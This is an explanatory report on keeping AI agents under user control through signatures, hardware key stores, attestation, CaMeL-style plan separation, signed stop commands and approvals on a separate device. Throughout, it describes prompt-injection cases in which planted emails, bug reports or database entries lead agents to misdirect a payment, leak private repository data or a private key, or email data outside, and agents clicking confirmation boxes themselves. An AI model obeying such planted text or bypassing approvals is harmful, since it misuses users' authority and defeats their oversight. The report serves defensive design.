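# Signed commands, hardware attestation and operating-system permissions as user control over AI agents

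## How agents hold their users' authority, and what signatures and secure hardware can add

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out for a user through software tools. People use agents to read mail, pay bills and push code to shared repositories. Each of these jobs requires giving the agent some of the user's authority, in the form of a password, key or token that a bank or a code host accepts as standing for the user. Text that the agent reads while working can mislead it into misusing that authority.

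Engineers have proposed several ways to keep the user in control. All of them make part of the decision depend on something the agent cannot alter: a signing key it cannot reach, a processor that can prove what software it is running, or a permission that the operating system enforces. Security engineers call such a component a trust anchor. They assume that it is trustworthy and base their trust in the rest of the system on it.

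### A 480-euro invoice

Suppose a user receives an invoice for 480 euros from a supplier and tells an agent to pay it. The language model only takes in and produces text. Around it sits the agent runtime, ordinary software that launches the model, passes it text and carries out its tool calls. With no protection added, the payment goes like this:

1. The runtime passes the user's instruction to the model.
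2. The model calls the mail tool, and the runtime fetches the recent messages. One contains the invoice. Another comes from an attacker, who writes in the supplier's name that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number.
3. The model produces a tool call: pay 480 euros to the new account.
4. The runtime attaches the user's access token and sends the request to the bank.
5. The bank finds that the token is valid and moves the money.

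The amount is right, the user did ask for the payment, and the bank received a token it had issued itself. The bank is the relying party, the service that checks a credential before acting on it, and it had only the token to check.

That token is a bearer token, a secret that works for whoever holds it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how coding agents inherit any such secrets in the developer's environment, such as a GitHub access token or a publishing token in a configuration file. The paper cites an analysis by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 53% of the servers relied on static keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing narrower tokens that expire.

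A user can lose control of such a token in two ways. An attacker can steal it and use it from another machine or, without stealing it, get the agent to misuse it. The attacker in the invoice example does the second, so better storage for secrets would not have prevented the loss of the 480 euros.

### Why the planted email works

In this attack, usually called prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. When one customer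 named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the records.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority for their own purpose. Stricter rules about file names did not help much, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write to unusual places. Hardy favoured using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The customer would supply one for the debugging output and the staff another for the statistics, and the compiler would never handle a bare file name. In the invoice example, the user would give the agent an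 authority to pay that already contains the supplier's account, so an email could not change the account number.

In a compiler, a specific line of code performs each write, and a programmer can attach the right authority to that line. A language model, however, receives the user's request, the invoice and the planted email as one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can stop that attack completely by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. They cannot do the same for a model, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises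 designers to limit what a misled model can do.

Developers tag each piece of text as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well the model's internal activations reflect these tags. They placed identical web text inside each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the activations. Since the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then tested it on text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. On three of the models, the classifier estimated a 79% to 88% probability that this was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The models date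 from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result offers a mechanism for what security engineers had seen in practice. The label "this came from an email" is only one of several cues the model uses, and an attacker controls the others.

### Hashes, signatures and key stores

A hash function *H* turns a message of any length into a short value, often 256 bits long. Changing one digit of an account number in the message gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same value.

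A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The user keeps the private key *sk* and gives the bank the public key *pk*. To sign a payment order *m*, the user's device computes

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

and the bank runs Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if someone with the use of *sk* signed exactly that order. If an attacker changes the account number on the way, the hash changes and the check fails.

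This does not yet stop replay, in which an attacker records a valid signed order and sends it again. The bank would receive a second, perfectly good order for 480 euros. To prevent that, the bank issues a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once, and the device includes it in the order. An expiry time limits how long an unused order stays good. The full message is then

*m* = (pay, 480 EUR, supplier's account, name of the bank, nonce, expiry)

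Including the bank's name in what is signed stops a hostile service from collecting a signature and using it elsewhere. Passkeys, the sign-in key pairs that now replace many passwords, have the same protection. The browser fills in the site's name, so any signature a fake site collects is useless at the real one. In Ganesan's design for agents, the runtime takes the name from the live network connection, and the model cannot influence it. A counter that must rise with every signature also lets the service detect a cloned key.

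All of this fails if an attacker copies *sk*. A hardware key store is a chip, or a protected area of a chip, that signs with a private key but never releases it. Examples include the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many PCs, the Secure Enclave in Apple devices, USB security keys and the hardware security modules in data centres. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, point out that even careful software storage puts the key into ordinary memory at some point, where a sufficiently privileged program can read it. With a hardware key store, the computer holds only a reference that is meaningless outside the current session. But signing is slower, taking about 341 milliseconds on the TPM they tested, against about one millisecond in software. When twenty agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, nearly all because the agents' sessions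 expired while they waited.

The chip has no information about what the user wants. If a misled agent submits an order to pay the attacker's account through a valid session, the chip signs it, and the bank receives the wrong payment with a valid signature. Sambrook and Sovio's central point is that hardware storage stops key theft but doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. A key broker, a separate program that controls the keys and stands between them and the agent, has to decide which requests get signed. To give the broker something to compare the request with, Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the user fix the amount and the recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

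The reliability of such an arrangement depends on its trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The guarantee that a key never leaves the chip depends on the chip and its firmware. The guarantee that only payments the user wanted are signed also depends on the broker, the operating system underneath it and the screen on which the user reads the order.

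Attestation lets a remote party check part of that base. The hardware signs a hash of the software on the machine, and the bank compares the hash with the value it expects before accepting an order or releasing a secret. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of attestation with trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor whose code and memory even the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change.

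### What "verifiable control" can mean

People who promise verifiable control over agents can mean at least three things by it, and a design can deliver one without the others.

They may mean that the command came from the user, or that the action stays within limits the user set. A signature on the words "pay the supplier's invoice" establishes that the command came from the user, but the agent can still send the money to the wrong account. Whether the user's limits prevent this depends on what they are. A cap of 500 euros lets the wrong payment through, while a list of permitted accounts stops it.

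Or they may mean that a third party, such as the bank's fraud department or a court, can check both of these afterwards. Bearer tokens are poor evidence, because the bank's log shows only that someone used the token, and Ganesan notes that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from its user's. In Ganesan's design, the key broker writes a signed record whenever it grants or refuses a signature, and each record includes the hash of the previous one. An administrator who switches the broker off leaves a provable gap in the records.

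### Four attackers

A tool that works well against one attacker can be useless against another. Most attacks fall into one of four cases.

- Someone who plants text writes an email, web page or bug report that the agent will read. This attacker has no access to the machine and can achieve only what the agent itself is able to do.
- Malicious code on the same machine, for example the install script of a tampered software package, runs with the user's privileges. It can copy any token that the agent can read. It cannot copy a key out of a chip, but it can request signatures for as long as it runs.
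- A hostile service or network records what the agent sends and replays it, or poses as the bank. Nonces, expiry times and signatures that name the service deal with most of this.
- Whoever runs the computer, such as a cloud provider or a company's administrator, can read its memory and replace its software, including the agent runtime and any ordinary key broker.

Designers disagree most about whether to trust the operator, the person who runs the computer. Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine, and Sambrook and Sovio assume that the core of the operating system is intact. Forough and colleagues assume a compromised cloud operator, who can copy an agent's conversation history or alter a tool's output in transit, and argue that software defences alone cannot stop such an operator. The untrusted operator can also be the user, as when a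 bank wants proof of what ran on a customer's laptop.

### Credential incidents, 2025 and 2026

*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs in May 2025, shows how planted text can make an agent misuse a broad token. The researchers set up a public code repository and several private ones under one account, and posted a malicious bug report in the public one. They then asked an agent running on the model Claude 4 Opus to look at the open bug reports. The agent fetched data, including the fictional user's salary, from the private repositories and published it in the public one. The connector's code had no flaw and nobody stole the token, so a hardware key store would not have helped. A token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak. The agent's software asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many users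 choose "Always Allow".

OpenClaw, an open-source agent with full access to its user's computer, became popular in January 2026. Matvey Kukuy, whose company sells security for agents, emailed a prompt injection to an inbox that an OpenClaw agent managed, then asked the agent to check the mail. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* (2026) reports that the agent replied with a private key from the machine. Kukuy wrote that this took five minutes, in a post quoted by ForkLog (2026). This too was a demonstration, but here a hardware key store would have helped, because the agent could not have read the key. In the same weeks, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, according to MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. Anyone who found one of these panels could get credentials without misleading the model.

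Newer models resist planted text better. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) reports on a public contest to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by email. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials. This is good evidence that such an agent can protect secrets, but weaker evidence that it would resist a false invoice, because the contestants had to make the agent break a rule. Following the planted email only requires the agent to pay a supplier at its current account, which is the job the user gave it.

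The large thefts came from malicious code. In August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, in an attack known as "s1ngularity". The code searched developers' machines for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) counted 2,349 distinct credentials in 1,079 of these repositories, and treats each repository as one machine. About half of the credentials still worked when the company checked. The attackers then used stolen tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. They also tried to get AI tools already on the machines to help with the search. The tools produced the requested file on 95 of the 366 systems where the attackers tried this, and some tools explicitly refused.

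A worm known as Shai-Hulud appeared the following month in npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It stole developers' tokens, used them to log in to the registry and published infected versions of more packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 compromised packages. A new version infected more than 400 in August 2026 and also searched for AI tools' credentials. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), this version could spread only through tokens that allowed publishing without a second authentication factor. In October, The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported another infected package.

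Ganesan judges that hardware-held keys would have blocked the Nx theft, and that requiring a person to approve each publication would have blocked the worm. Both judgements concern a design that nobody has fully built, but the reasoning about theft is sound, because the malware took files and the keys would not have been stored in files. The case for hardware is weaker against planted text, where the two demonstrations support different conclusions.

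### Five proposals and four questions

Designers have drawn on these tools in five main ways. In the invoice example they would work roughly as follows.

- The agent acts only on signed instructions. The user signs the request to pay, and the planted email, which lacks the user's signature, carries no authority.
- A person signs each important action on a separate device. The user reads the amount and account number on a phone or security key before the bank will pay.
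- The user signs limits in advance, known as a mandate, and the agent acts freely within them. The limits might name the supplier's account and a maximum of 500 euros.
- The operating system holds the agent's permissions and keys. The agent asks for a payment, and software it cannot change decides whether to sign.
- The agent runs in hardware that others can check. The bank verifies which software sent the order, and the operator of the computer cannot tamper with it.

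The value of signatures and secure hardware depends on four questions, and the evidence on them is uneven. The first is whether a valid signature shows what the user wanted, since the user may have signed something vague or relied on a false account number. The second is whether people check what they approve or just press "yes" after repeated requests. The third is whether the hardware withstands attacks on the chips themselves. The fourth is whether the trust anchor is controlled by the user or by the company that made the device, runs the cloud or decides which software counts as genuine.

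## The case for agents that act only on signed instructions

The planted email works because a model identifies the speaker partly by how the text sounds, and an attacker can imitate the user's tone. The most direct remedy is to have the user sign every command with a private key and to build the agent so that it acts only on commands that carry the user's signature, which an attacker cannot forge.

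In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) argue that agents should act only on signed instructions because other defences only reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. A filter that looks for suspicious wording fails when the attacker rephrases, and training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't rule it out. A signature check rejects unsigned text however it is worded, and an attacker can defeat it only by stealing the key or breaking the cryptography.

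### What the user signs and what checks it

Suppose the user types "pay the supplier's invoice, 480 euros" on a phone, and the agent runs on another machine. The agent runtime there has the user's public key. A signed command then goes through these steps:

1. The phone writes the command in a canonical form, which means that there is exactly one way to turn it into bytes. Otherwise a stray space or a different order of fields would change the hash, and honest commands would fail. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, sorts the descriptive fields alphabetically and fixes the character encoding and the date format.
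2. The phone adds the name of the agent that should carry out the command, a nonce, a counter and an expiry time.
3. The phone hashes all of this and signs the hash: *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(command, agent, nonce, counter, expiry)).
4. The runtime verifies *s*. It also confirms that the message names this agent, that the expiry time has not passed, that the nonce is new and that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. If any check fails, it discards the message.
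5. The runtime records the nonce and counter, and only then passes the command to the model.

In the last step, the runtime records the counter before the payment, because a crash between the two could otherwise let the same command run twice.

Naming the agent in a signed command stops anyone from giving a household agent's command to a business agent with access to a larger account. But the name can stay the same after someone alters the agent, so Goswami's draft standard, Agentic JWT, identifies an agent by a checksum of its system prompt, tools and configuration.

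Ordinary code does all of this quickly. Peh measured 2.24 milliseconds to sign and check two pieces of text, about 0.04% of the total request time.

In the invoice example, these checks stop several attacks completely. A stranger who manages to message the agent and orders a payment gets no response, because the message has no valid signature. The runtime also rejects a command that someone has altered or replayed, just as the bank would reject such a payment order. Peh tried one forgery, in which the attacker's text contained a fake block of trusted instructions with a made-up signature, and the checking program rejected it. One trial is enough here, though it wouldn't be for a filter, because the result follows from the mathematics of signatures and the trial only had to show that the code worked.

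None of this protects against the planted email. The user signed the order to pay, but the agent has to read mail that the user will never sign in order to carry it out.

### Signed and unsigned text in one context

After the checks, the runtime puts the user's command and the supplier's emails into the same stream of text. The model cannot verify a signature, so whether it follows the command or the email depends on its training. Since 2024, researchers have published designs that address this gap in different ways.

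An early signed-instruction scheme, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), used no cryptography. One model replaced every deletion request in the user's commands with the invented word "toeowx", and a second model produced a working delete command only when it saw that word. Planted requests to delete files, in several languages and phrasings, never succeeded. The user's own commands worked every time with GPT-4, and between 73% and 100% of the time with a small fine-tuned model. But the invented word is a bearer token, because anyone who learns it can put it in any sentence. The model that reads the word might also repeat it. The scheme protects only the verb, so if the protected word were "pay", the agent could still take the account number from an attacker's email.

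Peh replaced the secret word with real signatures. A program wraps each piece of text in tags that label it, for example as trusted instructions or untrusted content, and signs the text and label together. A gateway checks the signatures before the model receives anything. Peh tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on restaurant reviews that contained planted instructions to output a perfect score. Without the tags, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, and with them none did.

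The signatures probably had little to do with that drop. In the tagged runs, Peh also told the model never to obey untrusted segments, an instruction missing from the untagged runs. Each planted order was inside a review that the application had signed as untrusted, so the signature check passed every time. The attacks failed because the model complied with the label. Peh acknowledges that signing establishes where text came from but not how a model will interpret it, and hopes developers will train future models to respect such tags.

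Training of this kind helps, but attackers can still get around it. One early method, StruQ, fine-tuned models to take instructions only from a marked part of the input. According to the survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to under 2%, but attacks optimised by computer against the model still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

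Rajagopalan and Rao extend signatures to the instructions that an agent writes for itself. To pay an invoice, an agent might give itself the sub-tasks "find the invoice", "read the account number" and "send the payment". In their design each sub-task is a signed record that includes its parent's signature, the user's original request and a policy. The policy can only shrink:

*P*(child) = *P*(parent) ∩ *P*(tool) ∩ *P*(organisation)

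A sub-task may use a resource only if all three policies allow it, and a prohibition in any of them is final. So if the user's original request prohibits reading passwords, no chain of sub-tasks can gain permission to read them, however thoroughly an attacker has misled the model.

However, the agent signs the sub-tasks with its own key. If a misled agent writes "send 480 euros to the new account", the record still has a valid signature and can be traced step by step to the user's request. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". They add an optional check in which another model scores how far a sub-task has drifted from the original request. In the invoice case, that score would probably show little drift, because the user did ask the agent to pay the supplier.

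Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) report in their companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows*, that their system blocked every attack and no legitimate action in 174 test cases. They credit signatures with stopping impersonation and replay, but list prompt injection among the attacks that policy stops. In their example, a poisoned document leads the model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, and the file tool blocks it only because a rule forbids any file with "credential" in its name. Blocking every attack therefore depends on somebody having written the right rule beforehand, and for the invoice the rule would have to specify which accounts the agent may pay.

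Several drafts submitted in 2026 to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, check the model's output instead of its input. *The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) and *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) both attach a signed statement of what the user authorised to each action the agent takes. A service can then compare the action with the statement before carrying it out. How well this catches a misled agent depends on how specific the statement is, as with approvals and mandates, which these drafts closely resemble.

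### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

The best answer to the problem of mixed text is for the agent to decide what to do from the trusted command alone and use all other text only as data. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built a working system based on the idea, called CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

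Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
mail    = find_email(sender="supplier", about="invoice")
details = quarantined_model("Extract amount and account number", mail)
pay(amount=details.amount, account=details.account)
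```

An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. The text of the email goes into the variable `mail`, which the planning model never reads. The second, quarantined model reads it and returns an amount and an account number, but cannot call any tool. An order in the email to forward the user's whole inbox has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards mail. Security engineers use the term control-flow integrity for this property, which means that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan.

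An attacker's email can still change the data that the plan uses. If the email gives a false account number, the quarantined model extracts it correctly and the program sends the payment to that account, as planned. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes the same weakness in all agents that set their plan in advance.

To handle this case, CaMeL's interpreter also labels every value with its origin and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A policy for `pay` could require that the account number come from the user or a list of saved payees, so the interpreter would refuse a number that came from an email. It would also refuse the genuine number in a new supplier's first invoice, and the user would have to step in.

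The protection depends on how detailed these policies are. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. It concludes that using two models does not stop such attacks, because the quarantined model passes the attacker's values on to the plan. Tracking the origin of data can stop them, but only with fine-grained policies, which are hard to write and often make the agent less useful.

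CaMeL and signed commands complement each other. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request, so a malicious request produces a malicious plan. A signature check in front of the planning model blocks requests from strangers, but it does not help when the user pastes an attacker's text into a command and signs the result.

### Results and costs of CaMeL

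Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text. Tallam and Miller, citing the original work, report that agents completed 67% of the tasks under CaMeL's strict default policy. Weak models do much worse. In tests with the small model GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the rate of successful attacks from 30.66% to zero, but also cut the rate of completed tasks from 63.54% to 29.97%.

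Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on the original CaMeL. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up, without data policies. "Extended CaMeL" is their version of CaMeL, which also protects messages between agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With extended CaMeL |
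|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL gave it no measurable benefit on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show such models are safe, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. In a large public contest where attackers could adapt, they succeeded against every leading model included. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model is that CaMeL's guarantee about the plan does not depend on how clever the planted text is.

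CaMeL makes agents less flexible. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the planning model has to fix its plan before it sees any data. If the supplier emails that the invoice is on a web portal, an ordinary agent opens the portal, while a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. The planning model also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so developers have to document every tool more fully.

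CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add instructions, according to *ToolFence* (2026), and Peh puts its token use at 2.8 times the normal amount. Tallam and Miller add that its policies take work to maintain, since each tool needs its own and a large company may have hundreds of tools.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost everything an agent needs to know is untrusted. The planning model first writes the whole program, including loops and alternative branches, without seeing the screen. An isolated model then reports what is on the screen, and the program uses that report to pick a branch. An attacker who controls part of the screen can influence which branch runs but cannot add a new one, so the amount of protection depends on what the branches contain.

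### Where the separation breaks down

The small failures in the table, at 0.5% and 0.4%, share a cause that also matters for signed instructions. When one agent gives work to another, the second treats the first as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly handled the summary as untrusted data, but then inserted it into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated that whole sentence as its user's request, and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outside address.

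A signature on messages between agents would not have prevented this, because the coordinating agent did send the message. The extended version of CaMeL splits each message into an instruction that may not contain anything from a tool and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. It blocked all the attacks in the test, and for the two strongest models it reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by 0.85 percentage points compared with ordinary CaMeL. It applies only to agents arranged in a hierarchy, because agents that share a memory or message each other freely have no single point at which to enforce the split.

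The interpreter also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), whose criticisms Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, showed that it can lose track of influence that passes through a condition. Suppose a program sets `urgent = False` and changes it to `True` only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips the change and `urgent` keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the email. A policy that relies on the label will then be wrong. The extended version has the same flaw, so its guarantee holds for the design but not yet fully for the code. Tallam and Miller point to leaks that no label covers. For instance, a program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number reveals the number to anyone who can count the requests.

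### Signed commands to stop

A user who notices the false account number while the agent is still working will want to stop it at once. A stop command sent to the model as text has all the problems above. The model may not read it until the current tool call finishes, and planted text may already have led the model to treat such messages as tests. A stop command therefore needs a channel that bypasses the model and leads to ordinary software that can act on it.

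A stop command should still be signed, or any stranger could halt the agent. A command to resume needs stronger protection, because someone who replays an old "resume" can restart an agent that the user has just shut down, while replaying an old "stop" only causes a nuisance. The counter prevents such replays.

Which component has to obey a command to stop an agent depends on what has gone wrong. If the model has been misled but the machine is sound, the agent runtime can end the session and refuse further tool calls. If malicious code controls the machine, the runtime may ignore the command, so the user has to send it to something outside the machine, such as a key broker on another device or the bank. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao keep the public keys of all agents in a central registry, and each tool looks up the agent's key before it acts on a request. If an administrator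 removes the key, the agent's next request fails, whatever the agent or its runtime does. This works only if the tools check the registry every time, because a tool that keeps its own copy of the key will accept requests until it refreshes the copy.

An attacker who controls the network can also block the stop command, and the bank cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that nobody sent. Expiring permissions solve this because the agent must stop unless the user renews them. Rajagopalan and Rao give each session its own key, which expires automatically. If a permission lasts ten minutes and only the user's device can renew it, an attacker who blocks all messages also blocks the renewals, and the agent loses its authority within ten minutes. The bank or the broker has to measure the time, because malicious code could set back the clock on the agent's own machine. A shorter period limits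 the damage further, but the agent then halts halfway through a job whenever the user's phone loses its connection.

Neither revocation nor expiry reverses a payment the bank has already made. Both also apply only to authority exercised through the component that enforces them. If the agent has a separate bearer token for the code host, or has started other agents with their own keys, the user has to revoke that token and those keys separately.

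## The case for a person signing each important action on a separate device

A stop command can't recover money that the bank has already sent, so the best time to involve the user is just before the payment. In this proposal, the agent prepares the order, and the user reads the amount and account number on a separate device and signs the order with a key stored in that device. The bank sends the money only after this approval, meaning a person's signature on one specific action.

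Approvals protect the user even when everything on the agent's side has failed. Suppose the planted email has misled the model, and malicious code has taken over the runtime and copied every token on the computer. The attacker can submit any order to the bank, but the bank pays only when it receives a signature from the user's separate device. CaMeL relies on someone writing the right policy beforehand, while an approval relies on a secure device, a bank that checks the signature and a user who reads two lines of text.

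Foundation's *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026) makes this case at length. Foundation sells hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The paper still makes a good main point, which is that policy software and browser prompts usually run on the same machine as the agent, so an attack that reaches the agent may reach them too. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can click "yes" in a confirmation box by itself, and malicious code can display a fake one. The password manager 1Password removes its buttons from any browser tab that an agent is controlling so that the agent cannot click them.

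### What you see is what you sign

Engineers call the goal "what you see is what you sign". A system achieves it only under four conditions:

- The device has a trusted display, a screen that neither the agent nor its host computer can alter.
- Ordinary code produces the text on the screen from the order itself. If the model wrote the text, a misled model could describe a payment to the attacker as "supplier's invoice, November".
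- The key signs a hash of that same order, including every field that affects where the money goes.
- The bank carries out that order and does nothing else on the strength of the signature.

In the invoice example, suppose that the supplier's account number ends in 4417 and the attacker's in 9052. The payment then goes like this:

1. The misled agent asks the bank to pay 480 euros to the account ending in 9052.
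2. The bank adds a nonce and an expiry time, and sends the complete order *m*′ to the user's device.
3. Code on the device turns *m*′ into text and displays the amount and the full account number.
4. The user compares the number with the one on an earlier invoice, sees that it has changed and refuses to sign. The bank doesn't pay.

The attacker could let the user approve an honest order *m*, with the account ending in 4417, and then try to change the number. But the device has signed *H*(*m*), which does not match the hash of the altered order. The attacker therefore has to change the number before the user signs, when the change will appear on the screen.

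The person's one remaining job is to notice a wrong number, which they can do only if they read the prompt and know the right number. The bank's code can make this easier, for example by adding a line, based on the bank's records, to show that the user has never paid this account before.

Payments suit this method because most of the risk lies in two fields. Other actions are harder to show on a small screen. For a software release, Foundation suggests displaying the code version, the target system, the related ticket and the level of risk. But a code version is usually identified by a hash, and a person can't tell from the hash what the code does. The user would also have to trust whoever judged the level of risk.

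### Login screens, bank rules and wallets

The idea of a protected channel between a person and a computer dates back to at least 1985, when the US Department of Defense's evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, required the more secure classes of computer to have a trusted path. A trusted path connects the user directly to the trusted part of the system, and other programs cannot imitate it. Without one, a program could draw a false login screen and collect passwords. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in to Windows addresses the same concern, since only the operating system can respond to those keys.

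European law already requires something close to an approval for online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank must normally tell the customer the amount and the payee, and obtain an authentication code specific to both (dynamic linking). Changing either one invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once. The bank must also protect this information from alteration throughout the process. A European bank that follows the normal procedure would therefore not pay the 480 euros on the agent's token alone.

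The rule does not require a signature over the whole order. Some code-generating devices have only a numeric keypad, so customers cannot enter the letters in an international account number. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows codes computed from a meaningful part of the account number, or from none of it, as long as a change of payee still invalidates the code. A bank can meet this condition by storing the order on its server and tying the code to the stored copy. In that case, the code alone cannot show which account the customer approved, and a court has to rely on the bank's records.

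The rule works even less well for bulk payments. A company can approve a batch with one code that covers the total amount and the specified payees. A firm pointed out in a question to the European Banking Authority that one batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. Nobody would read them all on a phone, so an agent that pays a company's invoices in batches could include one false account without even an attentive person noticing.

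Customers often approve payments on the same phone they use for banking. The regulation allows this but requires the bank to use a separated secure environment on the phone and to check that neither the phone nor its software has been altered. If the agent also runs on that phone, the user no longer has a separate device, and the protection depends on how well the phone isolates its programs from each other. The EU has agreed on a successor regulation that also covers strong authentication. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expected that banks would have to comply from the first half of 2028.

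Hardware wallets come closest to meeting the four conditions. A phone or laptop prepares a cryptocurrency transaction, and the wallet shows the destination, amount and fee on its own screen and signs after the owner presses a button. Owners need this because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment. The protection is weaker when a transaction is too complex for the wallet to translate into text, because the owner sees only a hash or raw data and has to trust the computer's description. This weakness contributed to the Bybit theft of 2025.

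### Android Protected Confirmation

Google built a trusted display into Android in 2018. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* explains how an app and a bank use it. The app first creates a key that can sign only text the user has confirmed, and the phone's hardware issues a certificate to prove this to the bank. For each payment:

1. The bank sends the app a nonce.
2. The app asks the phone to display a short text, such as "Pay 480 EUR to account ...".
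3. Software in the phone's trusted execution environment takes over the screen and shows the text.
4. The user confirms with a physical button, and the key signs the text together with the nonce.
5. The bank checks the signature, the nonce and the text before it pays.

The user has approved only the text, so the bank has to check it carefully. Android Developers recommends that the bank run the same text-generating code as the phone and compare the two results character by character. This is a simple way to meet the second and fourth conditions, because the bank never has to interpret the text. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls Android and its kernel, the core of the operating system.

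Phone makers have to do a lot of work to provide that guarantee. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected confirmation implementation*, every component needs trusted firmware, including the one that drives the display, since a compromised display driver could hide the message. Any chip that Android controls must be unable to send an electrical signal that imitates a button press. The secure-input part of Google's sample code, NotSoSecureInput, offers no security by itself, so each manufacturer has to supply the protection. Android Developers also warns that the prompts may not work while accessibility services are running, which could exclude blind users who rely on a screen reader.

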